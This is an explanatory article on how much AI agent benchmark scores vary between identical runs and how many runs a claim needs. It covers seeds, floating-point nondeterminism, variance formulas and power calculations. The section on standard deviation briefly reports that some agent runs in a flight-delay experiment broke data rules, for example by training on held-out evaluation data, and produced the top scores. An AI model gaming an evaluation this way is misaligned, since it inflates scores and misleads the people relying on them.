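# Statistical reliability of AI agent evaluations with few runs

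## Runs, seeds, tasks and the claims a score can support

The statistical reliability of an AI agent evaluation is the degree to which repeating it would give the same result. An agent here is a system that acts step by step towards a goal, such as a program that has learned to play Atari games, a learned controller for a robot arm, or a language model that repairs software. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the average score. Agents rarely behave identically twice, so the average changes between repetitions, and many published averages come from only one to five repetitions.

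Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported software problems in which automated tests decide whether a repair works. One of their agents used the language model Qwen3-32B, set to always pick the most probable next word. Over ten runs with the same setup, it solved between 19.8% of the problems (99) and 25.2% (126). A developer who ran the benchmark once could have honestly reported either score.

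Newer systems' scores also vary. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of program optimization, the agent Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds. It came first in all three, so an agent's score can vary without changing its rank.

### Terms

The *agent* is the complete system under test. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the agent is the trained *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each situation. With a language model, the agent is the model plus its *scaffold* (or harness), which is the prompts, tools and control code through which the model acts. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, also includes the stopping rule, the resource budget and the method of judging success. A leaderboard row describes all of these together.

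An *attempt* is one execution of an agent on one task; papers also call it a rollout, trial or episode. An *evaluation run* is one pass through a benchmark with one attempt at each task, so N runs over M tasks make N × M attempts. A *training run* produces one policy to test, trained from a fresh random start. Reinforcement-learning papers often call a training run simply a "run", and readers who miss this will misjudge how much evidence a table contains. A *seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by the seed.

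The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run value due to limited sampling. It shrinks as runs accumulate, but the standard deviation between runs does not, because it measures how much single runs differ. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For large samples, the 95% interval is usually the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With only a few runs, the interval needs to be wider than that.

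All of this assumes that a score has a "true value", but the same score can have several, depending on what it is meant to estimate. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the *estimand*.

### Where the randomness enters

Training is the earliest source of variation. Two policies trained with the same algorithm differ because their neural networks start from different random weights, and because each learner tries different actions and so collects different data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) compare these two causes to nature and nurture in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. The differences can compound, since what a policy has learned so far determines what it experiences next.

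A language model adds randomness each time it writes. It produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how evenly the probability is spread across tokens, and temperature zero means taking the most probable one. An unlucky draw may change only the wording of a chat reply, but it can change what an agent does. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent for which a few different tokens determine whether it looks up an order or escalates the case, which changes the starting point for its next step. In the SWE-bench experiment, repeated attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

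Runs can still differ at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes mainly because servers process users' requests together in batches. The same batch gives the same result every time, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, and a different size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. Hardware also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports slightly more variation in token probabilities on one type of GPU than on another under the same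 settings.

Scores can also vary with the environment, because web pages change, databases update and connections time out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally that pass rates drift with the time of day. Its evidence on computing resources is firmer. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, one model with one scaffold scored 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under strictly enforced limits.

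That gap differs from run-to-run randomness because a memory limit applies in every run. A laboratory could run the benchmark a hundred times and obtain a very tight interval around a score that a laboratory with other limits would never get. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to recalibrate the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

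The grader can vary too. Automated tests usually give the same verdict on the same work, but a language model judge may not. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, ran its judge three times over identical recordings of two agents, and the scores moved by up to 1.9 points.

### What a fixed seed does and does not settle

Fixing the seed replays the same sequence of random draws. Hydari and Iqbal explain that, to produce exactly the same text, two copies of a language model need the same weights, input and decoding code, identical arithmetic, and random number generators in the same state. The first token then matches, so the input for the second token matches, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole machine can arrange this, and it is useful for tracing a fault.

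Users of hosted models mostly can't make runs repeatable by fixing a seed. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a best effort and does not guarantee identical outputs. Some models no longer let users control the temperature either. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A seed also can't prevent a web page from changing between runs. Reinforcement learning has the same problem on a smaller scale. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that differences caused by the GPU and the software may remain even with a fixed seed.

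Replaying a run perfectly doesn't show whether its result would hold with other seeds, which is the main question. If an agent scores 25% with seed 7 and 25% again when seed 7 is rerun, the match confirms that the software is repeatable, but not whether seed 8 would produce 20%. Agarwal and colleagues ask whether similar findings would appear with "new independent runs under different random conditions", and answering that requires new seeds.

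Giving two agents the same seed does not make chance affect their scores equally. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls seed-fixing brittle because it works only on an identical model. If the model changes slightly, the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities, so they select different tokens.

### Four claims from one number

A score of 25% can support at least four claims, which differ in what an evaluator may hold fixed and what must vary.

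| Claim | Held fixed | Has to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This agent on these tasks | Agent, tasks | Attempts |
| This agent on similar new tasks | Agent | Attempts, tasks |
| This training method | Training recipe | Attempts, training runs |
| This model under any scaffold | Model | Attempts, scaffolds |

A claim about a training method or a model can also extend to new tasks, and then the tasks have to vary as well.

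A score can support a claim about the listed tasks or about similar ones. Sometimes only the listed tasks matter, as in Wang's examples of a driving-theory test with published questions and a set of important open problems. More often, a benchmark represents a wider kind of work. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A always gets 50 right and model B always gets 52. B is certainly better on those questions. On 100 new questions of the same kind, each model's count would typically change by about 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better at that kind of question.

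Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* as guidance for the US standards agency NIST. In *New Report*, its announcement of the guidance, NIST calls accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the larger population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

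"Similar" also needs a definition. SWE-bench draws more problems from some code repositories than from others. As Huang points out, the plain average over all 500 problems and an average that weights each repository equally estimate different quantities. Adding runs doesn't change which quantity each average estimates.

**Policies and training methods.** Patterson and colleagues compare a trained policy to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze many times measures that rat precisely but samples the subspecies only once. Suppose half of a method's training runs produce a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, and the other half produce one that succeeds 50% of the time, so the method averages 70%. A laboratory that trains once, happens to get the better policy and tests it a thousand times will find a success rate of 90%, give or take about 2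 points. That is accurate for the policy but 20 points above the method's average. Ten thousand more attempts would not reduce this error, because they would still come from a single training run.

Agarwal and colleagues follow this rule: they average 100 test episodes after training and count the result as one score. Lopsided outcomes like those in the invented example above do occur. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on a simple navigation task, about 5% of the training runs ended very badly. Testing one good policy could not have revealed those failures, though they don't matter to a customer who will use that very policy.

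An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified over ten runs under one scaffold and 34.9% over ten runs under another. A second coding model, DeepSWE-preview, which had trained on the second scaffold, solved 31.4% and 34.4%. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points under the first scaffold and by half a point under the second, and neither gap alone measures the difference between the models. Huang argues that a claim about models alone needs a study designed to support it, such as one with several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and scaffold for much the same reason.

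### The variance formula

For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the difference between a claim about "these tasks" and a claim about "similar tasks" can be written in one line of algebra. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving task i, and let the score be the average over M tasks with N attempts at each.

Start with the tasks held fixed. One attempt at task i is a biased coin flip with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaging N independent attempts divides that by N, and averaging over the tasks divides the mean of the results by M. Now let the tasks themselves be a random sample from a large pool. Some samples are easier than others, which adds Var(pᵢ)/M, where Var(pᵢ) measures how much the agent's chances differ from task to task. Together:

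Var(score) = [ Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N ] / M

The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the general formula, which also covers partial credit. Wang calls the two parts of the variance data noise and prediction noise. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws. When they come in related groups, such as one question in many languages, the real uncertainty can be much larger than the formula gives.

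If the claim is only about the released tasks, those tasks are not a sample, so the Var(pᵢ) term vanishes and more runs can bring the uncertainty as close to zero as the budget allows. If the claim is about similar new tasks, the term stays, and the variance cannot fall below Var(pᵢ)/M without more tasks, however many runs are added.

With one run per task, the bracket always equals p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average chance of success. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. The first agent's score is the same in every run and the second's varies, but a single run of each looks alike. The usual standard error from one run is therefore sound for claims about similar new tasks, but generally too large for claims about the released ones.

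The formula also explains why Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce a score's variance. In his example of a true-or-false test, the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(pᵢ) is 1/12 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 1/6. At temperature zero, every pᵢ above 1/2 becomes 1 and every pᵢ below 1/2 becomes 0. The attempt term falls to zero, but Var(pᵢ) rises to 1/4, which is what the two terms summed to before. A single run is therefore exactly as uncertain as it was, and averaging more runs no longer helps.

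The same algebra applies to training, with R trained policies in place of the M tasks and K attempts by each policy in place of the N attempts at each task. When R is 1, increasing K to 1,000 shrinks only the attempt term. It doesn't reduce the variation between policies, which can't be estimated from a single policy.

Researchers came to use few runs because each one takes a lot of compute. In 2021, when three to ten runs were typical, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that five training runs on each of 50-odd Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU days. Language-model agents don't need retraining between runs, but in an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a single pass through SWE-bench Verified used about 213 million tokens on average.

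## Measuring how much scores differ between identical runs

### Early measurements in reinforcement learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained the TRPO algorithm ten times on the HalfCheetah task, changing only the random seed. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy, and in HalfCheetah a simulated two-legged body learns to run. Henderson and colleagues split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve, which plots score against amount of training. The two averages were so far apart that a reader would have taken them for different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken literally, this p-value means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 600 tries.

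Both groups came from the same recipe, so any difference between their averages was due to chance. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the paper shows only one of them. The result therefore shows that averages over five runs can differ greatly, but not how often they do. The result mattered at the time because some papers averaged fewer than five training runs, and others reported only the best few of many.

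In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) measured how much scores vary after training. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds for each combination, and had each resulting policy play 100 games. On Q\*bert, policies trained with A2C tended to score either low or high, so scores near their mean of 2,425 (standard error 54) were among the rarest. On Breakout, the scores of policies trained with PPO2 covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, so a mean of 209 ± 3 gave little indication of the score in the next game.

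On Seaquest, all ten policies from a third algorithm had similar score distributions. A researcher who ran each policy for only a few games would have seen ten different averages and might have attributed the differences to the training seeds, when they came from variation between games. Clary and colleagues therefore want papers to report the full score distribution, which requires more games but no more training.

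### Freezing, repeating and recording

To measure this variation in a language-model agent, an evaluator first holds constant everything they can control: the model version, scaffold, prompts, temperature, token and time limits, and the machine. Seemingly minor details can change scores substantially. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, three public implementations of TRPO with the same network layout averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, each over five training runs. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same small model's score on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters.

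Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, give a careful example of freezing. Their agents had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They scored each program by its AUC on a million flights that the agents never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They combined three scaffolds with two language models and ran each of the six agents 52 times, with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Each machine ran all six agents, so a slow machine would not put only one agent at a disadvantage. They could not freeze the software and routing behind the hosted models, so their results include the effects of any changes the provider made during the two days of runs.

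The evaluator then repeats the whole evaluation N times, each time from a clean start. Repeating only the failed tasks would raise the score, because unlucky failures could turn into passes but lucky passes would never be retested. Scores from runs in a single quiet hour may also vary less than the agent's scores usually do, and Anthropic advises spreading the runs over different times of day and several days.

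*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing each attempt's outcome with the identity of its task. The natural format is a table with one row per task and one column per run, which should include missing attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on 100 software tasks and scored 3,495 of the 3,500 possible attempts. Perfect agreement between runs is also worth checking. When the benchmark's contributors tested a new task, they ran a leading model on it five times and had to investigate if all five scores were zero, since either a broken grader or an impossible task could produce that result.

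### Standard deviation and range

Each column of the table gives one score. If r₁ to r_N are the scores and r̄ is their mean, the standard deviation between runs is:

s = √[ Σ(rⱼ − r̄)² / (N − 1) ]

On *Accelerate Bench*, Hy4-Preview scored 34.61, 32.74 and 40.18 in its three runs, with a mean of 35.84. The differences from the mean are −1.23, −3.10 and 4.34, and their squares add up to 29.96. Half of that is 14.98, and its square root is the standard deviation, 3.87 points. The seven other agents with three runs had standard deviations between 0.55 and 3.41 points.

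Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 3.87 points from three runs has a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 24 points. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval is 1.0 to 2.7 points.

Many papers give the lowest and highest score instead. Adding runs can widen this range but never narrow it. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with a hundred. An agent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would therefore show a range of about 2.5 points after three runs and 7.5 after a hundred, without any change in its behavior. Two papers' ranges are comparable only if they used the same number of runs. The range also depends on only two of the runs, so one unusual score can widen it greatly.

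Outliers also inflate the standard deviation, though less, and it is useful to find out what happened in those runs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores. Without them, the median agent's standard deviation fell from 0.0133 to 0.0107 AUC, which was still larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' averages. Rerunning finished programs from scratch changed the scores by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from what the agents did rather than from the scoring.

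For tasks graded pass or fail, the variance formula gives an upper limit on the standard deviation between runs on fixed tasks. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the limit is 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 9.1 points for 30. A measured value well above the limit suggests that something affected many tasks in the same run, such as an overloaded server. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs of nine small models, with the most variation on tests of 30 and 40 questions. The upper figures are too large for independent attempts, so they probably describe the gap between the best and worst runs.

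### Tasks that change verdict

The table also shows which tasks changed verdict. Many can change even when the total barely moves, because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 320 of 500 tasks in one run and 322 in the next, a rise of 0.4 percentage points. If it solved 40 tasks only in the first run and 42 only in the second, then 82 tasks changed verdict, or 16% of the benchmark.

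Between two identical runs, some tasks change from solved to unsolved and others change the other way, and most of these changes usually cancel in the total score. If a run solves task i with probability pᵢ, the task's result differs between two runs with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If tasks also succeed or fail independently, each task adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of tasks solved in one run. The expected number of changed results is therefore 2s², where s is the standard deviation between runs, counted in tasks. On a 500-task benchmark, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points is 7.5 tasks, which implies an average of about 112 changed results between two runs.

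Partial-credit scores also vary more between runs on individual tasks than in total. On Accelerate Bench, agents' total scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, while the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

Results on individual tasks can also explain a spread in the total score. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) tests agents that either fill in and submit a form or halt because the case has a fault. Three repeats of the procedure that prepares an agent for this work produced agents that submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid cases. The large spread in their accuracy therefore came mostly from whether they submitted forms at all, not how accurately they filled them in.

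Some agents' scores vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures the speed of agents that operate a computer, an agent using the model Astra got the same partial-credit score in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. Its total score still had a standard deviation of 1.79 points. That figure would result if the other two tasks, worth 2 points each, both lost all their credit in the same run, so the two failures may have had a common cause.

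### Ten runs of twelve configurations

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on a large scale. They tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, under two scaffolds. One scaffold, nano-agent, is a minimal program they wrote themselves, so none of the models can have trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview trained with it. Each model ran at its developers' suggested temperature (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at zero. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts and 1.88 million tool calls.

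The table gives the mean percentage of problems solved, followed by the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
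| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. This is roughly the spread expected from ten normally distributed scores with these standard deviations. A developer who ran two versions once each could therefore see a gain of 2 or 3 points even if the new version were no better.

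According to the abstract, the standard deviation is above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", but this is true of only three of the six temperature-zero configurations. The standard deviation was higher than at the suggested temperature in four of the six and lower in none. Ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero makes scores vary more, since chance could account for even the largest increase, from 0.7 to 1.2. But the experiment gives no sign that temperature zero makes them vary less.

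One model, DeepSWE-preview, did much worse at temperature zero, losing 11 points under nano-agent and 15 under R2E-Gym. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to make runs more repeatable may therefore measure a weaker agent than the one people will use.

Vrdoljak and colleagues write that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit of 138 tasks found material problems in 59.4% of them. Faulty tasks affect what a score means, but all ten runs included the same faults, so the faults alone do not explain why the runs differed.

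### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Even at temperature zero, rounding can change which token a model picks. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), also published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, shows how large the rounding errors can be. Many models calculate in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is about 1.0078.

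The order of addition changes the rounded sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 by 0.8%. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* why batch size affects this order. To keep the chip busy, the software may split a long sum into parts, add up each part separately and combine the subtotals. How it splits the sum depends on the batch size. CPUs and Google's TPUs have the same problem, according to Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025).

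In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model picked "know" in one answer and "have" in another because their probabilities changed from 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" to 46.64% and 46.65%.

Gond and colleagues measured how quickly texts diverge after such a change. They had Llama-3.1-8B write 512-token answers to 350 requests, first one at a time and then while the server grouped requests into changing batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. A second difference usually followed the first almost immediately.

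Long outputs are much harder to repeat exactly than short ones. If one token in 10,000 changed at random, a 20-token answer would match its repeat 99.8% of the time, but a 50,000-token attempt would match less than 1% of the time. This may be why *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, reports that temperature zero greatly reduces variation, while Bjarnason and colleagues found no such reduction for agents.

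More precise arithmetic removes most of the differences. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 mathematics problems at temperature zero, using twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, the text differed between setups on more than 90% of the problems. With FP32, a 32-bit format, it differed on 2.2%. Accuracy varied far less than the text, with a standard deviation across the twelve setups of 1.04 points with BF16 and 0.12 with FP32. On the 30 problems of AIME'24, the standard deviation was 9.15 points with BF16 and zero with FP32.

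FP32, however, doubles memory use and running time. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer an alternative, a mode that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Gond and colleagues tested eleven simultaneous requests, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second if just one request used this mode. Their own system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, checks it in short stretches and redoes a stretch only if the check fails. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explores whether extra training can make a model less prone to token changes between identical runs. All of these methods require control of the model or the server, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

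Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent's runs can differ because its tools may return different results. For example, a command may finish just before a time limit in one run and just after it in the next, so the model receives a different message. When Anthropic enforced strict memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a brief spike in memory use could shut down an agent's workspace mid-task. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% after it removed the limits. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour time limit for every task and includes repairs to 19 tasks that were unreliable or had faulty specifications.

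### From one token to a different verdict

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found that the runs still diverged at temperature zero, but a sentence or two later than at the suggested temperature. For DeepSWE-preview under nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the suggested temperature and 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was 9 and 32.

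In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero tried to add a method to Paginator, a class in Django, a framework for building websites. Their first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run guessed which file held the class and searched only there. It had the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, causing a syntax error. The second run searched the whole directory, examined the code more closely and solved the task.

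The example shows how a small difference can grow, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. Any two attempts with different verdicts must first differ at some token, and most pairs with the same verdict also diverge early. To test whether token 94 decided the outcome, a researcher would have to restart the model many times from each version of the token and compare the success rates.

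Different text can also lead to equally good work. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, at temperature zero, wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment, all of them correct. The versions differed in things like variable names and comments.

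## Choosing the number of runs

When an agent's score rises by 2 points after a scaffold change, a developer can misjudge the gain in two ways. A *false positive* is declaring a difference between two equally good agents, and a *false negative* is missing a difference that exists. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, or one minus the false-negative rate for that size. Most researchers accept a 5% false-positive rate, called the *significance level*, and aim for 80% power.

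Any experiment has high power to detect huge differences and low power to detect tiny ones, so the evaluator has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, written δ, based on how the result will be used. A team that would switch models only for a gain of 3 points doesn't need an experiment that can detect a gain of 1 point. The choice of δ should not be based on the gap in a small first test, because luck may have produced much of that gap.

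### The formula for two agents

If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the number of runs each agent needs is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n. The gap between two independent averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n), because both averages vary. If the agents are equally good, the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero 5% of the time, so 1.96 standard errors is the threshold for a significant difference. If the true difference is δ, the observed gaps vary around δ, and 80% of them are above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, that point must be at the threshold, so δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives n = 2(2.8σ/δ)².

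The number of runs needed per agent is approximately n = 16(σ/δ)², where σ is the standard deviation of scores across runs, δ is the difference to detect, and 16 is 2 × 2.8² = 15.68 rounded up. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs, as does doubling σ. If the two agents have different variances, their sum replaces 2σ², which gives n = 8(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ².

For a fixed set of tasks and a σ of 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the number of runs per agent is 15.68 × 1.5² / δ², or 35.3 / δ². Rounded up, that is 4 runs for a difference of 3 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. For the 1-point difference, the two agents would make 72 passes through SWE-bench Verified in total and use about 15 billion tokens, at 213 million per pass.

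Bjarnason and colleagues publish the same calculation for other values. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs per agent if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, the lowest they measured, and 51 if it is 1.8 points, the highest. Stricter standards also require more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 14 runs per agent at the 1% significance level and 20 at the 0.1% level. Keeping the 5% level but raising power to 95% takes 15.

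An evaluator with a fixed budget can instead solve the formula for the smallest difference that a given number of runs can detect. The table gives this difference for 80% power and a σ of 1.5 points. The last column includes the small-sample correction explained below.

| Runs per agent | Formula | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | No test possible |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
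| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

With one run each, an evaluator is likely to detect only differences of about 6 points or more, and only if they know σ from other experiments.

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. With one run each, the observed gap must exceed 4.2 points to be significant. If the true gain is 2 points, the test detects it only about 15% of the time, and whenever it does, the observed gain is at least twice the true one.

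### When σ is itself an estimate

The 1.96 in the formula assumes σ is known, but the evaluator has to estimate it from the same few runs. That estimate is sometimes too low, which makes an ordinary gap look unusually large. The t-test allows for this by raising the threshold. With four runs per agent, a gap has to exceed 2.45 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. With three runs, the threshold is 2.78. With only one run per agent, there is no variation from which to estimate σ.

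The threshold now depends on n, so no simple formula gives the number of runs. Software calculates it using the *noncentral t-distribution*, which describes the test's result when a true difference exists. In the worked example, the 4, 9 and 36 runs become 6, 10 and 37. The correction matters most for the smallest experiments. Four runs per agent would give only about 66% power to detect the 3-point difference, rather than 80%.

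*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) applies the correction to a different design, which compares each scaffold's score before and after a language model revises it. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points. The simple formula (without the factor of 2, since each change is already a difference) gives 12 scaffolds for detecting an average gain of 10 points, 45 for 5 points and 124 for 3. The corrected numbers are 14, 47 and 126.

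A larger danger is underestimating σ when planning. Evaluators often estimate it from a *pilot*, a small first experiment. If scores are normally distributed, a pilot of three runs has a 22% chance of giving less than half the true standard deviation. Because n is proportional to σ², the formula would then give less than a quarter of the runs needed. The t-test would still keep false positives near 5%, but it would probably fail to detect the difference the experiment was designed to find.

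Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* how a small pilot can lead to too few runs. In their example, the correct σ gives 17 training runs per algorithm, but a σ that is 40% too low, an error they considered plausible with five pilot runs, gives 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives. The figures of 17 and 7 are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. The two-sided formula above gives somewhat larger numbers.

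Twenty pilot runs may cost more than the experiment itself. An alternative is to pool the variances of several similar agents. With eight agents and three runs each, as on Accelerate Bench, the 95% interval for the pooled σ is about 0.75 to 1.5 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three runs of one agent. Pooling assumes that the agents' scores vary about equally between runs, which is worth checking.

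*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how unstable language models' reasoning scores are, used power analysis to work out how many runs are needed to measure the standard deviation (σ) itself. It calculates that nine runs give an 80% chance of showing that σ is above 2.1 points if its true value is 4. The benchmark uses 30 runs per configuration.

### Which test to use with few runs

In a 2018 paper, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five training runs on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms. Both sets came from the same implementation of DDPG, a method for learning continuous movements, yet two tests found a significant difference between them. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap test put the difference between 259 and 1,564 points.

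One such case could be bad luck, so they estimated how often it happens. They took 42 training runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested each pair for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test gave a false positive about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. The rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, extended the comparison to six tests:

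- The ordinary t-test and Welch's t-test use the scores themselves.
- The Mann–Whitney test and the ranked t-test replace the scores with their ranks.
- The permutation test shuffles the algorithm labels many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one.
- The bootstrap test redraws each group's runs with replacement and checks whether the middle 95% of the resulting gaps excludes zero.

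The simulated scores followed a normal distribution, formed two clusters, or had a long tail on one side. The real scores came from 192 training runs of each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3.

The bootstrap test had a very high false-positive rate unless each group had more than 40 runs. It only resamples the observed scores, so it cannot account for the parts of the distribution that a few runs miss. The permutation and ranked t-tests were also unreliable below five runs. The two rank-based tests had high false-positive rates when one algorithm's scores were symmetric and the other's had a long tail, and these rates rose as runs were added. This contradicts the common advice to use rank-based tests whenever scores are not normal.

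Welch's test was the most robust, but its false-positive rate still reached about 10% when one distribution had a long tail. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using Welch's test with a stricter significance level, such as 1%. By the formula, a 1% level requires about 50% more runs for the same power.

The table gives the power of Welch's test in their simulations with normally distributed scores, together with the number of runs they recommend for 80% power.

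| True difference | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 5% | 9% | 19% | About 100 |
| 1σ | 12% | 27% | 55% | About 20 |
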